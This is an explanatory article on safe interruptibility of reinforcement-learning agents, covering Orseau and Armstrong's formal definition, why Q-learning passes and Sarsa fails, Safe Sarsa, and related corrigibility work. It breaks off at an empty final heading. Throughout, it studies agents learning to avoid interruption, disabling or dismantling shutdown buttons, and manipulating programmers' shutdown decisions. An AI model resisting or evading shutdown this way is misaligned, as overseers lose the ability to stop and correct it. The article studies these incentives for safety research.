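# Safe interruptibility of reinforcement-learning agents

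## Reinforcement learning and the bias that interruptions introduce

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that the designers attach to outcomes they want. People who supervise an agent sometimes interrupt it, for example by halting a robot that is rolling towards a staircase or taking the wheel of a self-driving car. The agent keeps learning throughout, so the interruptions become part of its experience. If they reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the situations in which people step in, or to disable the means of interrupting it. If they increase its reward, it may learn to provoke them. A safely interruptible agent does none of these things and learns its task as if it would never be interrupted again. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart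 Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute introduced the idea in their 2016 paper *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

### How an agent learns

At each step of a reinforcement-learning problem, the agent is in some state, a description of its situation (for a robot, where it stands and whether it holds a box). It takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It chooses actions according to a rule called its policy, which may involve chance. Some tasks are divided into episodes, separate runs with a beginning and an end, like games of chess. Others continue indefinitely.

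The agent's goal is to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. The discount γ (gamma) is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps late counts for about 0.35, and a reward of 0.6 at every step forever adds up to 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Without a discount, the sum for an endless task could grow without limit, and two quite different policies might both have infinite returns.

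Most of the theory of safe interruptibility uses action values. The action value Q(s, a), or Q-value, is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. This return includes later rewards, so if a person is going to override the agent two steps later, the lost reward can lower the value of the action that led there.

Value-based methods keep an estimate of the action value for each state and action, and adjust it slightly after every step based on the reward received. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. If it always did, it would never discover actions it had underrated, so it also needs exploration. In a common method called ε-greedy, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

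Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, shifting its parameters so that actions followed by high returns become more probable. Many of these methods also learn values to compare returns against, but the agent does not choose actions by looking up the highest value. Orseau and Armstrong prove their results for value-based algorithms and for one idealised planner. They say it is unclear whether all algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and give as an example policy search, which includes policy-gradient methods.

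Learning methods also differ in whose behaviour they evaluate. An on-policy method estimates the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its random exploratory steps, while an off-policy method uses the data to estimate the value of some other behaviour, usually that of always taking the best action. If a robot takes a random step one time in ten while crossing a narrow ramp, on-policy learning gives the ramp a lower value because the robot sometimes falls off. Off-policy learning estimates the ramp's value for a robot that takes no random steps. If a supervisor's overrides take the place of the random steps, the on-policy estimate includes their effects, but the off-policy estimate need not. This is roughly why two textbook algorithms, the on-policy Sarsa and the off-policy Q-learning, respond so differently to interruptions.

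### Four things that people call interruption

An interruption is an outside override of the agent's actions. The term covers several kinds of events, which affect the agent's data differently.

Orseau and Armstrong analyse the case where an agent's actions are temporarily overridden. For one or more steps, the agent follows an interruption policy, a behaviour imposed from outside, instead of its own base policy. The interruption policy might make the agent step back from a cliff edge or stop moving, and an operator's remote control or an automatic detector might trigger the interruption. Time steps still accumulate during the override, so a robot that stands still for an hour logs an hour of steps without reward, and the learning rule receives all of them.

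During a pause, the agent takes no steps and collects no data, and it resumes where it left off. In a simulator, the environment can be paused too, and then the pause leaves no trace. A physical robot resumes in a world that has changed, so its log shows a jump between two states that its actions don't explain. One would also want an agent to plan for some stops. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that someone interrupts for an hour every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist, but it should leave its current task in a state where the stop does little harm. They think that this may need a completely different solution.

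Ending the episode means that someone stops the run early and returns the agent to a starting position, for example when a rover has strayed off its test ground. Learning continues in the next episode. What the agent learns then depends heavily on whether the learning rule counts the rewards that the run might still have brought as zero.

An agent that learns only from its own past cannot learn from a permanent shutdown, because no further steps follow it (though another agent trained on the same logs could). Resisting permanent shutdown therefore requires foresight more than trial and error. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) consider it straightforward to program simple agents to shut down at the press of a button. They see problems arising once an agent has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the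 button or manipulating the programmers.

### The warehouse robot

Orseau and Armstrong introduce the bias with a robot that can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more to the owners, so they set the reward for carrying at 1 and the reward for sorting at 0.6. But it rains on half of the robot's trips outside, and a person then has to shut it down quickly and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. In the task the owners specified, a trip outside is worth 1, but the shutdowns reduce its average reward to ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. This is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The same happens whenever it rains on more than 40 per cent of trips.

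Rewards have to be counted per trip, because the values in the paper's diagram do not give this result when counted per time step. The diagram splits fetching into going outside, which earns 0, and carrying a box in, which earns 1. That averages 0.5 a step, while sorting earns 0.6 at every step, so a robot that maximised its discounted return would stay inside even in perfect weather, whatever the discount. This does not affect the point of the example, and a reward of 2 per box would correct the arithmetic. Fetching would then average 1 a step in the dry and 0.5 with the shutdowns, and the intended reversal would follow for any discount above about 0.43.

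To see how the bias enters the estimate, suppose that the robot's estimate for going outside is 1 after a dry spell, and that each trip moves it a tenth of the way towards what the trip earned. Five rainy trips in a row lower it to 0.59. Sorting now looks better, so the robot stays in except when it explores, and the estimate has few chances to recover. If the owners then built a roof over the yard, the robot would keep forgoing 0.4 a trip until it had explored outside often enough to correct the estimate.

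The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the person who rescues the robot also brings in two boxes, and the reward counter credits them to the robot. A rainy trip now earns 2, so a robot that could see the sky would learn to go out when the clouds are dark.

If the shutdowns are a fixed part of the world, staying inside does earn more, so the robot is not malfunctioning when it learns to do so. Its behavior is biased only relative to what the owners wanted. Orseau and Armstrong attribute the problem to the interventions reaching the agent as part of the task, when they should count as external to it. They assume that the designers have already got the reward function right, which is open to dispute even in this example. If rain damages the robot, the owners may be glad that it learned to keep dry, and the shutdowns then carry information that the rewards left out. It makes sense for an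 agent to ignore its interruptions only when they carry no information that it should have about the task.

If we grant the assumption, the easy fixes do not work. Deleting the interrupted trips from the data is likely to introduce another bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. Switching to an off-policy method is not enough by itself. In the diagram, the shutdown is one of the things that can happen once the robot is outside, so any method that learns values accurately from such a record, including Q-learning, will arrive at 0.5 for the trip. Orseau and Armstrong therefore first change the record, treating the interruption as a change in the robot's behaviour, as if the robot had decided to do something other than carry a box. The rainy trips then no longer count against carrying. Off-policy learning can help only after this change.

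### A switch that works, and an agent that does not learn to avoid it

The warehouse robot's switch works perfectly, but the robot's behaviour has still adapted to avoid it. Whether a switch works depends on things like wiring, reaction time and, above all, whether the signal reaches the motors regardless of what the software is doing. An agent may still learn to avoid a working switch, depending on how its learning rule uses data from past interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) are more interested in this learning problem, and write in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". That undersells the work of designing emergency stops, but the distinction is sound. They summarise the goal as having agents learn the dynamics of the environment without learning the pattern of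 interruptions.

An unbiased learner can still have an unreliable off switch. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, points out that an AI indifferent to its off button has no motive to protect it, and may dismantle it if it needs the raw materials. In the 2016 proofs, the agent even ignores some button presses during training so that it still sees enough of its task. The chance of this shrinks towards zero over time, but ignoring any presses would be unacceptable in an emergency stop.

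An agent that plans ahead can have an incentive to influence whether it is interrupted even before the first interruption. Soares and colleagues study a model in which the agent acts once, the programmers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent gets the value of its ordinary goal if they don't press the button, and a fixed payoff for shutting down if they do. In an invented example, the ordinary goal is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. The agent can give up 1 unit of the ordinary goal to lower the chance of a press to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

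- Doing nothing is worth 5 + 0.5c, where c is the payoff for shutting down.
- Discouraging the press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better whenever c is below 7.75.
- Encouraging the press is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better whenever c is above 10.25.

The agent leaves the programmers alone only between these two figures, and the gap narrows as manipulation gets easier. Soares and colleagues remove both incentives in this small model by setting c equal to the most that the ordinary goal could yield, here 10. They say this does not solve the general problem, partly because they also want the agent to build only successors that obey shutdown commands.

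### Where the question came from

The idea of making both outcomes equally valuable goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes an AI wired to explosives that a person can detonate. Orseau and Armstrong begin their own account with Armstrong's 2015 proposal of "compensatory rewards" that cancel the bias from a single interruption. In the warehouse, this would mean giving the robot the missing reward of 1 whenever rain stopped it. They credit Soares and colleagues with using the idea that same year to make a large class of agents indifferent to a future change in their goals. The 2016 paper dealt with changes of behaviour rather than goals, and allowed any number of interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) presented it as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, an agent's disposition to help its operators correct or replace it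 and not to resist them. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) later covered both lines of work with one formula. For an agent neither to resist a change nor to bring it about, its compensatory reward must equal its expected reward before the change minus its expected reward after it. The paper explains that this compensation is zero for off-policy agents under interruption, because the reward function stays the same and their value estimates do not depend on the policy they follow. Press coverage of the 2016 paper was simpler. Newsweek reported that the researchers had "put forward the idea of an off switch", and The Christian Science Monitor's *How to stop robots from taking over* said scientists were developing a "kill switch". Business Insider's headline referred to Google's "big red button", though the article did mention agents learning to prevent human control.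 The button came from the 2016 paper's abstract, where the operator already has one and the worry is that the agent will learn to disable it.

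## The formal definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy. To define safe interruptibility, they compare what the agent has learned with what a perfect agent would do in its place if nobody ever interrupted it again.

### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three components:

- The initiation function I assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed so far. At 1 the agent should give way, and at 0 it should carry on. In the simplest case, which El Mhamdi and colleagues use, I is 1 while the button is down and 0 otherwise.
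- The bound θ (theta), also between 0 and 1, is the probability that the agent obeys when I is 1. It can change over time, so θₜ is its value at step t.
- The interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ is the behaviour that replaces the agent's own.

At each step, the agent follows the interruption policy with probability θₜI(h), where h is the history, and its base policy π otherwise. The result is called the interruptible policy, INTᶿ(π). Its probability of taking action a is

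INTᶿ(π)(a | h) = θₜI(h) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a | h) + (1 − θₜI(h)) · π(a | h).

Suppose the warehouse robot is in the yard, where its base policy is to carry a box with probability 0.8 and drive back empty with probability 0.2. The interruption policy is to stand still, θ is 0.9 and someone presses the button. The robot then stands still with probability 0.9, carries a box with probability 0.08 and drives back empty with probability 0.02. When nobody presses the button, I is 0 and the robot follows its base policy.

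The button's effect counts as part of the agent because θ and I describe how the agent responds once the signal has arrived, not how often people press the button. The environment is the rule that produces the next observation and reward after each action. This rule stays the same however often people interrupt, so the rainy trips in the warehouse example no longer count against carrying boxes. The definition also needs a fixed environment because "acting well without interruptions" would otherwise have no fixed meaning.

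This is a modelling choice, and engineers can still put the override in separate hardware that replaces the base policy's action. But it restricts what counts as an interruption, because the interruption policy has to choose from the agent's own actions. In the warehouse example, a person carries the robot indoors, which strictly fits the scheme only if the robot could have driven there itself. Otherwise the carrying is an event in the environment, and the bias can return.

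The scheme also assumes that nothing the agent does can alter I, θ or πᴵᴺᵀ. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that accept later updates, interprets the scheme more strictly, as working only if the agent's states include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signals. This seems too strict about the signals, since I depends on the history, which would include a remote control's signal. But a robot that could rewrite its own θ would fall outside the scheme.

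### Why θ starts below 1 and rises towards it

An agent that always obeyed might never learn its task. If someone stopped the robot every time it entered the yard, it would never try carrying a box from there or learn what reward that brings. When θ is kept below 1, the robot sometimes continues despite the signal and gets the experience it needs.

People want the button to work in the long run, so θ must tend to 1. Without this requirement, θ could stay at 0, no interruption would ever take effect, and any agent that learned its task would satisfy the definition.

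Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules for θ that allow enough exploration in a world with finitely many states, each reachable from every other. The first, θₜ = 1 − c′/log t, where c′ is a constant greater than 0 and at most 1, rises very slowly. With c′ = 1 and natural logarithms, a robot that acts once a second would still ignore about 7 per cent of signals after twelve days and almost 5 per cent after 32 years. A smaller c′ lowers these figures but slows exploration in the places where people interrupt the agent. The second schedule is 1 − c′/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to its current state. With c′ = 1, the agent ignores every signal on its first visit to a state and 1 per cent of signals after 10,000 visits. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could rise faster without losing the guarantee.

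Long interruptions are harder to sustain than these percentages suggest, because the agent makes a new random draw at every step to determine whether it obeys. At θ = 0.99, the chance that it obeys for 100 steps in a row is 37 per cent. A designer could change the formula so that one draw covers the whole interruption.

### Comparing the agent with a perfect one

Interruptions change where an agent ends up, so it would be unfair to compare its total reward with a perfect agent's. A robot that an interruption has kept in the yard for an hour has fallen behind for reasons unrelated to what it has learned. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start the perfect agent from the same position as the real one and compare how well each would do.

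The formal definition uses the extension value, written here in slightly simplified notation as Vₜ(π, π′). This is the expected discounted reward from step t onwards when policy π acts before step t and policy π′ acts from then on. The optimal policy π⋆ earns the highest expected discounted reward in the true environment without interruptions.

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if handing over to the optimal policy would, in the long run, gain nothing:

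Vₜ(π, π⋆) − Vₜ(π, π) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gain shrinks to nothing on average:

(1/t) Σₖ₌₁ᵗ [Vₖ(π, π⋆) − Vₖ(π, π)] → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

Each condition has to hold in every environment the agent might face. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) introduced both in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* as a standard for agents that start out knowing nothing about their environment. A weakly optimal agent can make infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as they take up a shrinking share of its time. The weaker condition is useful because the strong one is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in every computable deterministic environment, at least when the discount is also computable. An agent that acts partly at random can do better, because it can let its probability of exploring fall to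 zero and still explore infinitely often. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used this to build an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided it does not become more and more farsighted over time.

In both formulas, the same policy acts before and after step t. Safe interruptibility separates the two. An agent is safely interruptible if, after a long history full of interruptions, its base policy would do as well as the optimal policy from then on, supposing that the interruptions ceased. In symbols, a base policy π is safely interruptible if, for every initiation function I and every interruption policy πᴵᴺᵀ, there is a sequence θₜ tending to 1 such that

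Vₜ(INTᶿ(π), π⋆) − Vₜ(INTᶿ(π), π) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

This is the strong version, and the weak version again averages the gap over time. In both terms, the interruptible policy, including overrides, produces the history, and there are no overrides after step t. This formalizes "as if it would never be interrupted again". An agent that is safely interruptible only in the weak sense may keep avoiding the button forever, as long as it does so more and more rarely.

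### Two optimal policies, only one of which passes

Orseau and Armstrong prove in their Theorem 7 that the optimal policy π⋆ is safely interruptible. If π⋆ is the base policy, both terms of the formula are equal, so the gap is zero at every step. This holds for any interruptions and any θ, even if θ is 1 from the start.

One could therefore train an agent without interruptions until it finds the optimal policy, and then install the interruption button. Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve in agents that keep learning while people interrupt them. Q-learning is safely interruptible under suitable conditions, but ordinary Sarsa is not.

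Orseau and Armstrong also define a second kind of optimal policy, called int-optimal, which is the base policy that earns the most reward given that the interruptions will happen. They note that this makes it seem desirable for an agent to learn. In Theorem 8, they use an example with two states and a discount of 0.5 to prove that the int-optimal policy is not safely interruptible in general, even in the weak sense.

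The agent starts in the first state, where action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. In the second state, a gives 1 and b gives 0. People interrupt the agent only in the second state, by forcing it to take b.

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which earns 1 at every step and is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Always taking b in the first state is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8, and this value does not depend on θ because the agent never goes where people would interrupt it.

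Now let θ be 0.5 and keep the agent on a. It earns 1 at once. At the next step it earns 1 half the time, which after discounting adds 0.25. All later steps together could add at most 0.5, and only if no one interrupted again. The total is therefore less than 1.75, and the safe action b is the better choice. If both actions in the second state lead back to the first, the exact value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.5 × [(1 − θ) + 0.5V], and so V = 2 − 2θ/3.

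On this assumption, avoiding interruption pays as soon as θ exceeds 0.3.

| Policy in the first state | θ = 0 | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a, risk interruption | 2 | 1.8 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Take b, avoid interruption | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Once θ is high enough, the int-optimal agent stays in the first state forever, so it is never interrupted. Without interruptions, the optimal policy is worth 2 from that state, while the agent's own policy is worth 1.8. The gap is 0.2 at every step, so its average does not tend to zero. A different schedule for θ can't help, because θ must tend to 1 and will eventually pass the threshold.

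As θ approaches 1, the agent that passes the test keeps returning to the second state and being overridden, and its value falls to 1.33, about a quarter below that of the agent that avoids people. Designers who want safe interruptibility accept this loss to get an agent that does not learn to avoid them.

### What the definition leaves out

People now often use "interruptibility" more broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. An agent can satisfy the 2016 definition without having any of these properties.

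One gap in the definition is its treatment of permanent shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models permanent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave and where every reward is 0. In the formula above, every policy is worth 0 from that state on, so the difference in value is 0 and the agent passes regardless of what it had learned before. Lattimore and Hutter noticed the same problem with asymptotic optimality in general. An agent that enters an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because even the optimal policy could do no better from there. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent shutdown.

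The definition also doesn't require the agent to keep the shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair a broken button, or at least report it. The formula only compares values, so an agent that breaks the button can still satisfy the definition if breaking it doesn't lower the agent's value. If the agent gets reward for the button's parts, the optimal policy for a world without interruptions is to take the button apart. The signal would then never reach the agent, and *I* would stay at 0. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar trade-off for agents whose reward function people may want to change. An agent that ignores future changes lets people make them, but has no reason to protect the reward function from accidents. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, adds that a sufficiently advanced AI that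 knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want that code to keep existing.

Some later work is more permissive than Orseau and Armstrong's about agents that seek to be stopped. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the requirement that agents avoid causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that encouraging shutdown may be right when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

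The definition only concerns the limit, so it does not constrain behaviour at any particular time. An agent could resist every interruption for its first billion steps and still satisfy it. Where accidents can be irreversible, even a guarantee about the limit may be of little use. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will end up either destroyed or unable to reach the situations where it could be destroyed. The proof assumes that near-maximal reward cannot be sustained forever. To be sure of missing nothing, the agent has to keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it.

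The last gap is scheduled interruptions, such as a nightly stop at 2 a.m. or a stop that people announce in advance, which Orseau and Armstrong raise as future work. In these cases the definition can favor the wrong action. Suppose that at 1:30 a.m. the robot can start an hour-long job worth 10, which a stop would ruin, or a half-hour job worth 4. Without interruptions the long job is better, since two short ones are worth only 8, so a safely interruptible robot learns to start it and earns nothing when it is stopped at 2 a.m. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a related technique called effective disbelief, which makes an agent behave as if some event could never happen, so that an agent made to disbelieve that a coin will land heads will bet on tails at any odds.

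*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses causal indifference, a method that gives an agent no incentive to influence the instruction it receives but has it prepare for every instruction it might receive, including a stop. The paper also defines a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without expected harm to themselves. A safely interruptible agent need not be cautious in this sense. For example, a safely interruptible crane may drop its load when the operator presses the stop button.

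## Why Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa does not

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep their action values in a table. After every step, they move one entry towards an update target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate for a next action. They differ only in which next action's value they use, and this determines whether an interruption can lower the value of the action that led to it.

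### One interrupted step

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. The two updates are

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₓ Q(s′, x)]

Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)]

In Q-learning, maxₓ picks the highest estimate among all actions x in the next state. In Sarsa, a′ is the action that the agent executes there. (The name lists what the update needs: s, a, r, s′, a′.)

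The two-state example from the previous section shows the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa. In the first state, the risky action gives a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while the safe action gives 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, working gives 1 and idling gives 0, and an interruption forces the agent to idle. Both of these actions lead back to the first state. The discount is again 0.5.

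Suppose the agent has learned the correct values for a world without interruptions, which are 2 for the risky action, 1.9 for the safe one, 2 for working and 1 for idling. It now takes the risky action, earns 1 and arrives in the second state, where someone presses the button and makes it idle. Q-learning's target for the risky action is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because it uses the value of the best available action, which is still working, so the estimate stays at 2. Sarsa's target is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, because it uses the value of the action the agent took, which was idling. With α = 0.1, Sarsa's estimate falls to 1.95. After three such interruptions it is about 1.86, below the safe action's 1.9.

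When an interruption makes the agent idle, Q-learning updates the entry for idling, correctly recording that it earns nothing, and leaves the entry for working unchanged. This depends on the log recording the action the agent executed. If the log instead recorded working, the action the agent had chosen, Q-learning would attribute the missing reward to working and become biased too.

### The values each algorithm settles on

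In the long run, Q-learning values the risky action at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the safe one at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. These values don't depend on θ, the probability that the agent obeys the button, as long as the agent still sometimes gets to try working.

In the limit where θ is 1, the Sarsa agent always idles in the second state. If it prefers the safe action in the first state, that action is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. Idling is then worth 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9, and the risky action is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. Since 1.45 is less than 1.8, the agent does prefer the safe action, as assumed. For any fixed θ above 0.3, the same calculation gives the risky action a value of 1.95 − 0.5θ.

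| | Risky action | Safe action | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2 | 1.9 | Risky |
| Sarsa, θ = 0 | 2 | 1.9 | Risky |
| Sarsa, θ = 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Tie |
| Sarsa, θ = 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Safe |
| Sarsa, θ near 1 | 1.45 | 1.8 | Safe |

The previous section's figure of 1.33 for risking interruption at θ = 1 is the value of taking the risky action every time, while 1.45 is the value of taking it once and the safe action afterwards.

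In the second state, Sarsa's learned value for working is still higher than for idling (1.9 versus 0.9). The agent has therefore learned to avoid the place where people interrupt it, rather than the work itself.

### Why Q-learning passes

Orseau and Armstrong prove in their Theorem 14 that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense. The proof requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, and that there be only one set of values to which the Q-table can converge.

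If the agent stopped trying an action, its estimate for that action could stay wrong forever. The usual requirement is that exploration be "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration" (GLIE), meaning that the agent never stops exploring but explores more and more rarely. Orseau and Armstrong adapt this requirement to interruptions. The base policy must become greedy, always taking the action with the highest estimate, while the interruptible policy, which controls what the agent does, must still try every action in every state infinitely often.

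The second part concerns the Bellman operator H, which describes what the update does on average. It turns a table q into a new table:

(Hq)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[maxₓ q(s′, x)],

where E averages over the possible next states. The paper's Lemma 13 omits the γ, evidently a misprint. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, give the operator with the discount in place. Without it, the two-state example has no solution at all, because the risky action would be worth 1 more than working and working 1 more than the risky action.

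The discount γ makes H a contraction. If two tables differ by at most d in any entry, applying H to both reduces the difference to at most γd, because the rewards cancel and the highest entries of two matching rows can't differ by more than d. Applying H repeatedly therefore shrinks the difference between any two tables toward zero, and H leaves exactly one table, Q*, unchanged. Q* contains the optimal action values.

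The agent can't apply H directly because it observes one next state at a time, not the average over next states. An older convergence result for noisy processes covers this case if the learning rates for each entry meet two conditions. The rates must sum to infinity, so that the estimate can move as far as it needs to, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise dies out. A rate of 1/n at an entry's nth update meets both conditions.

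Neither θ nor the interruption policy appears in H. Interruptions change how often Q-learning updates each table entry, but not the value the entry converges to. Once the table has converged to Q*, the greedy base policy is optimal, as the definition requires.

Interruptions can still make learning much slower. Chen and Maguluri analyse Q-learning on independent samples from a fixed policy. On average, a full-sized update shrinks the largest error to at most 1 − D(1 − γ) of its previous size, where D is the share of steps that go to the rarest combination of state and action. With γ = 0.5, that factor is 0.95 when D is 0.1 and 0.9995 when D is 0.001. Their bound on the number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/D³, so halving D multiplies it by about eight. They say the bound isn't the best possible, and an agent under interruption follows a changing policy, so these figures are only a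 guide. But overriding an action makes it rarer, and as θ approaches 1 the agent hardly ever gets to try it.

### Why Sarsa fails

Sarsa does not ignore interruptions, even though it can learn the optimal values. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000) proved in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that it learns them under GLIE exploration. The random steps fade away, so the agent's behaviour becomes greedy and the values become optimal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* summarises this result and a second one, that Sarsa learns the value of a fixed policy if the agent follows that policy.

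Interruptions don't fade away. As θ rises to 1, the agent's behaviour moves further from its base policy wherever people press the button. In Sarsa's operator, the maximum in H gives way to a mixture,

θI(s′) × (average value of the imposed actions) + (1 − θI(s′)) × maxₓ q(s′, x),

where I is the initiation function from the definition. In Lemma 16, Orseau and Armstrong show that this operator is also a contraction, apart from a noise term that vanishes as exploration does. So Sarsa converges too, but to a table that depends on θ. In the two-state example that table favours the safe action, which leaves the same permanent gap as in Theorem 8. This proves Theorem 15, that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense.

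The argument is a little loose, because θ keeps changing and the table that Sarsa approaches changes with it. A more general theorem by Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, covers this case. The theorem allows the rule that picks the next action in the target to change over time, as long as it converges to a limiting rule and some table is consistent with that limiting rule. In the example, the table for θ = 1 is consistent with the limiting rule.

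### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one line. The update keeps its form,

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′)],

but a′ is now a fresh draw from the base policy in the next state, whatever the agent executes there. They call the result Safe Sarsa. If the base policy explores 10 per cent of the time, it works in the second state with probability 0.95, since half of its random choices are also to work. The target for the risky action is then 2 in 95 per cent of cases and 1.5 in the rest, whether or not anyone has pressed the button.

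Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense (Theorem 17) because it draws a′ from the base policy. Its operator is then the same as ordinary Sarsa's without interruptions. That operator is a contraction that does not depend on θ, so under the same exploration conditions the Q-table converges to Q*.

Safe Sarsa samples an action from its own policy for the update at every step, so it doesn't need a signal marking which steps were interrupted. It needs only the executed action and access to that policy. Q-learning doesn't need the signal either, which is convenient if the override is in separate hardware.

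A designer might still prefer Safe Sarsa to Q-learning. "On-Policy Learning" in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* warns that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when some actions bring large negative rewards. Safe Sarsa ignores the interruptions but still counts the agent's own exploratory slips, such as falls from a narrow ramp. Langlois and Everitt, who call the algorithm Virtual Sarsa, class it as on-policy, so the on-policy label alone doesn't predict how an algorithm responds to interruptions.

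Both guarantees depend on one-step targets. Designers often use longer targets to speed up learning, but interruptions can change these targets. A two-step version of Q-learning would add up the next two rewards before using a value from the table. After an interrupted visit to the second state, its target for the risky action would be 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, the same as Sarsa's. The standard correction, importance sampling, reweights each stretch of experience by how likely the evaluated policy was to produce it. Chen and Maguluri point out that the product of these weights can vary widely, and that methods that reduce this variation introduce bias.

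### How slowly the agent may stop exploring

To meet the exploration condition, Orseau and Armstrong pair each of their two schedules for θ with one for ε, the probability of a random action. The first pair, which depends on the number n of visits to the current state, is

ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n.

The second, which depends only on the time t, is

ε = c/log t and θ = 1 − c′/log t.

Like c′, the constant c is greater than 0 and at most 1.

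The square roots ensure that the agent keeps trying every action. Some actions are neither the agent's current preference nor the one the interruption imposes. While the button is down, the agent takes such an action only if it both ignores the signal and happens to explore. With m actions to choose from, the chance of taking a particular one on the nth visit is cc′/(mn). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent takes the action infinitely often. If ε and 1 − θ each fell as 1/n, their product would fall as 1/n², which has a finite sum, and at some point the agent would try the action for the last time. Without interruptions, ε could fall as 1/n, because the agent would only need to explore to take the action.

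The sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the agent in the example wrongly rates idling above working, and someone presses the button on every visit to the second state. With c = c′ = 1, it will try working, on average, about five times in its first 10,000 visits and about seven times in its first million.

The logarithmic pair keeps the agent acting more randomly. When c = c′, its exploration rate equals the share of interruption signals it ignores, so both fall equally slowly. To show that this is enough to reach every state, the proof relies on a long run of steps that are all exploratory and uninterrupted eventually occurring. In a world with two actions, where the agent can get anywhere in ten steps on average, the proof's lower bound on the chance of such a run after a million steps is below 10⁻⁴⁸. The actual chance is usually far higher, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how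 long learning will take.

An engineer would probably prefer a button that always works, which means setting θ to 1 from the start. Q-learning then loses its guarantee. In the example, the agent never gets to work in the second state, so that entry keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, Q-learning arrives at the same values as Sarsa, 1.45 for the risky action and 1.8 for the safe one, and avoids the button. If it is 10, the risky action's value is 6, and the agent keeps returning to the second state for a reward it never receives. Langlois and Everitt warn that an ε-greedy policy isn't guaranteed to explore when something modifies its actions, and their theorems require infinitely many visits as a separate condition.

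### Which assumptions survive in deep learning

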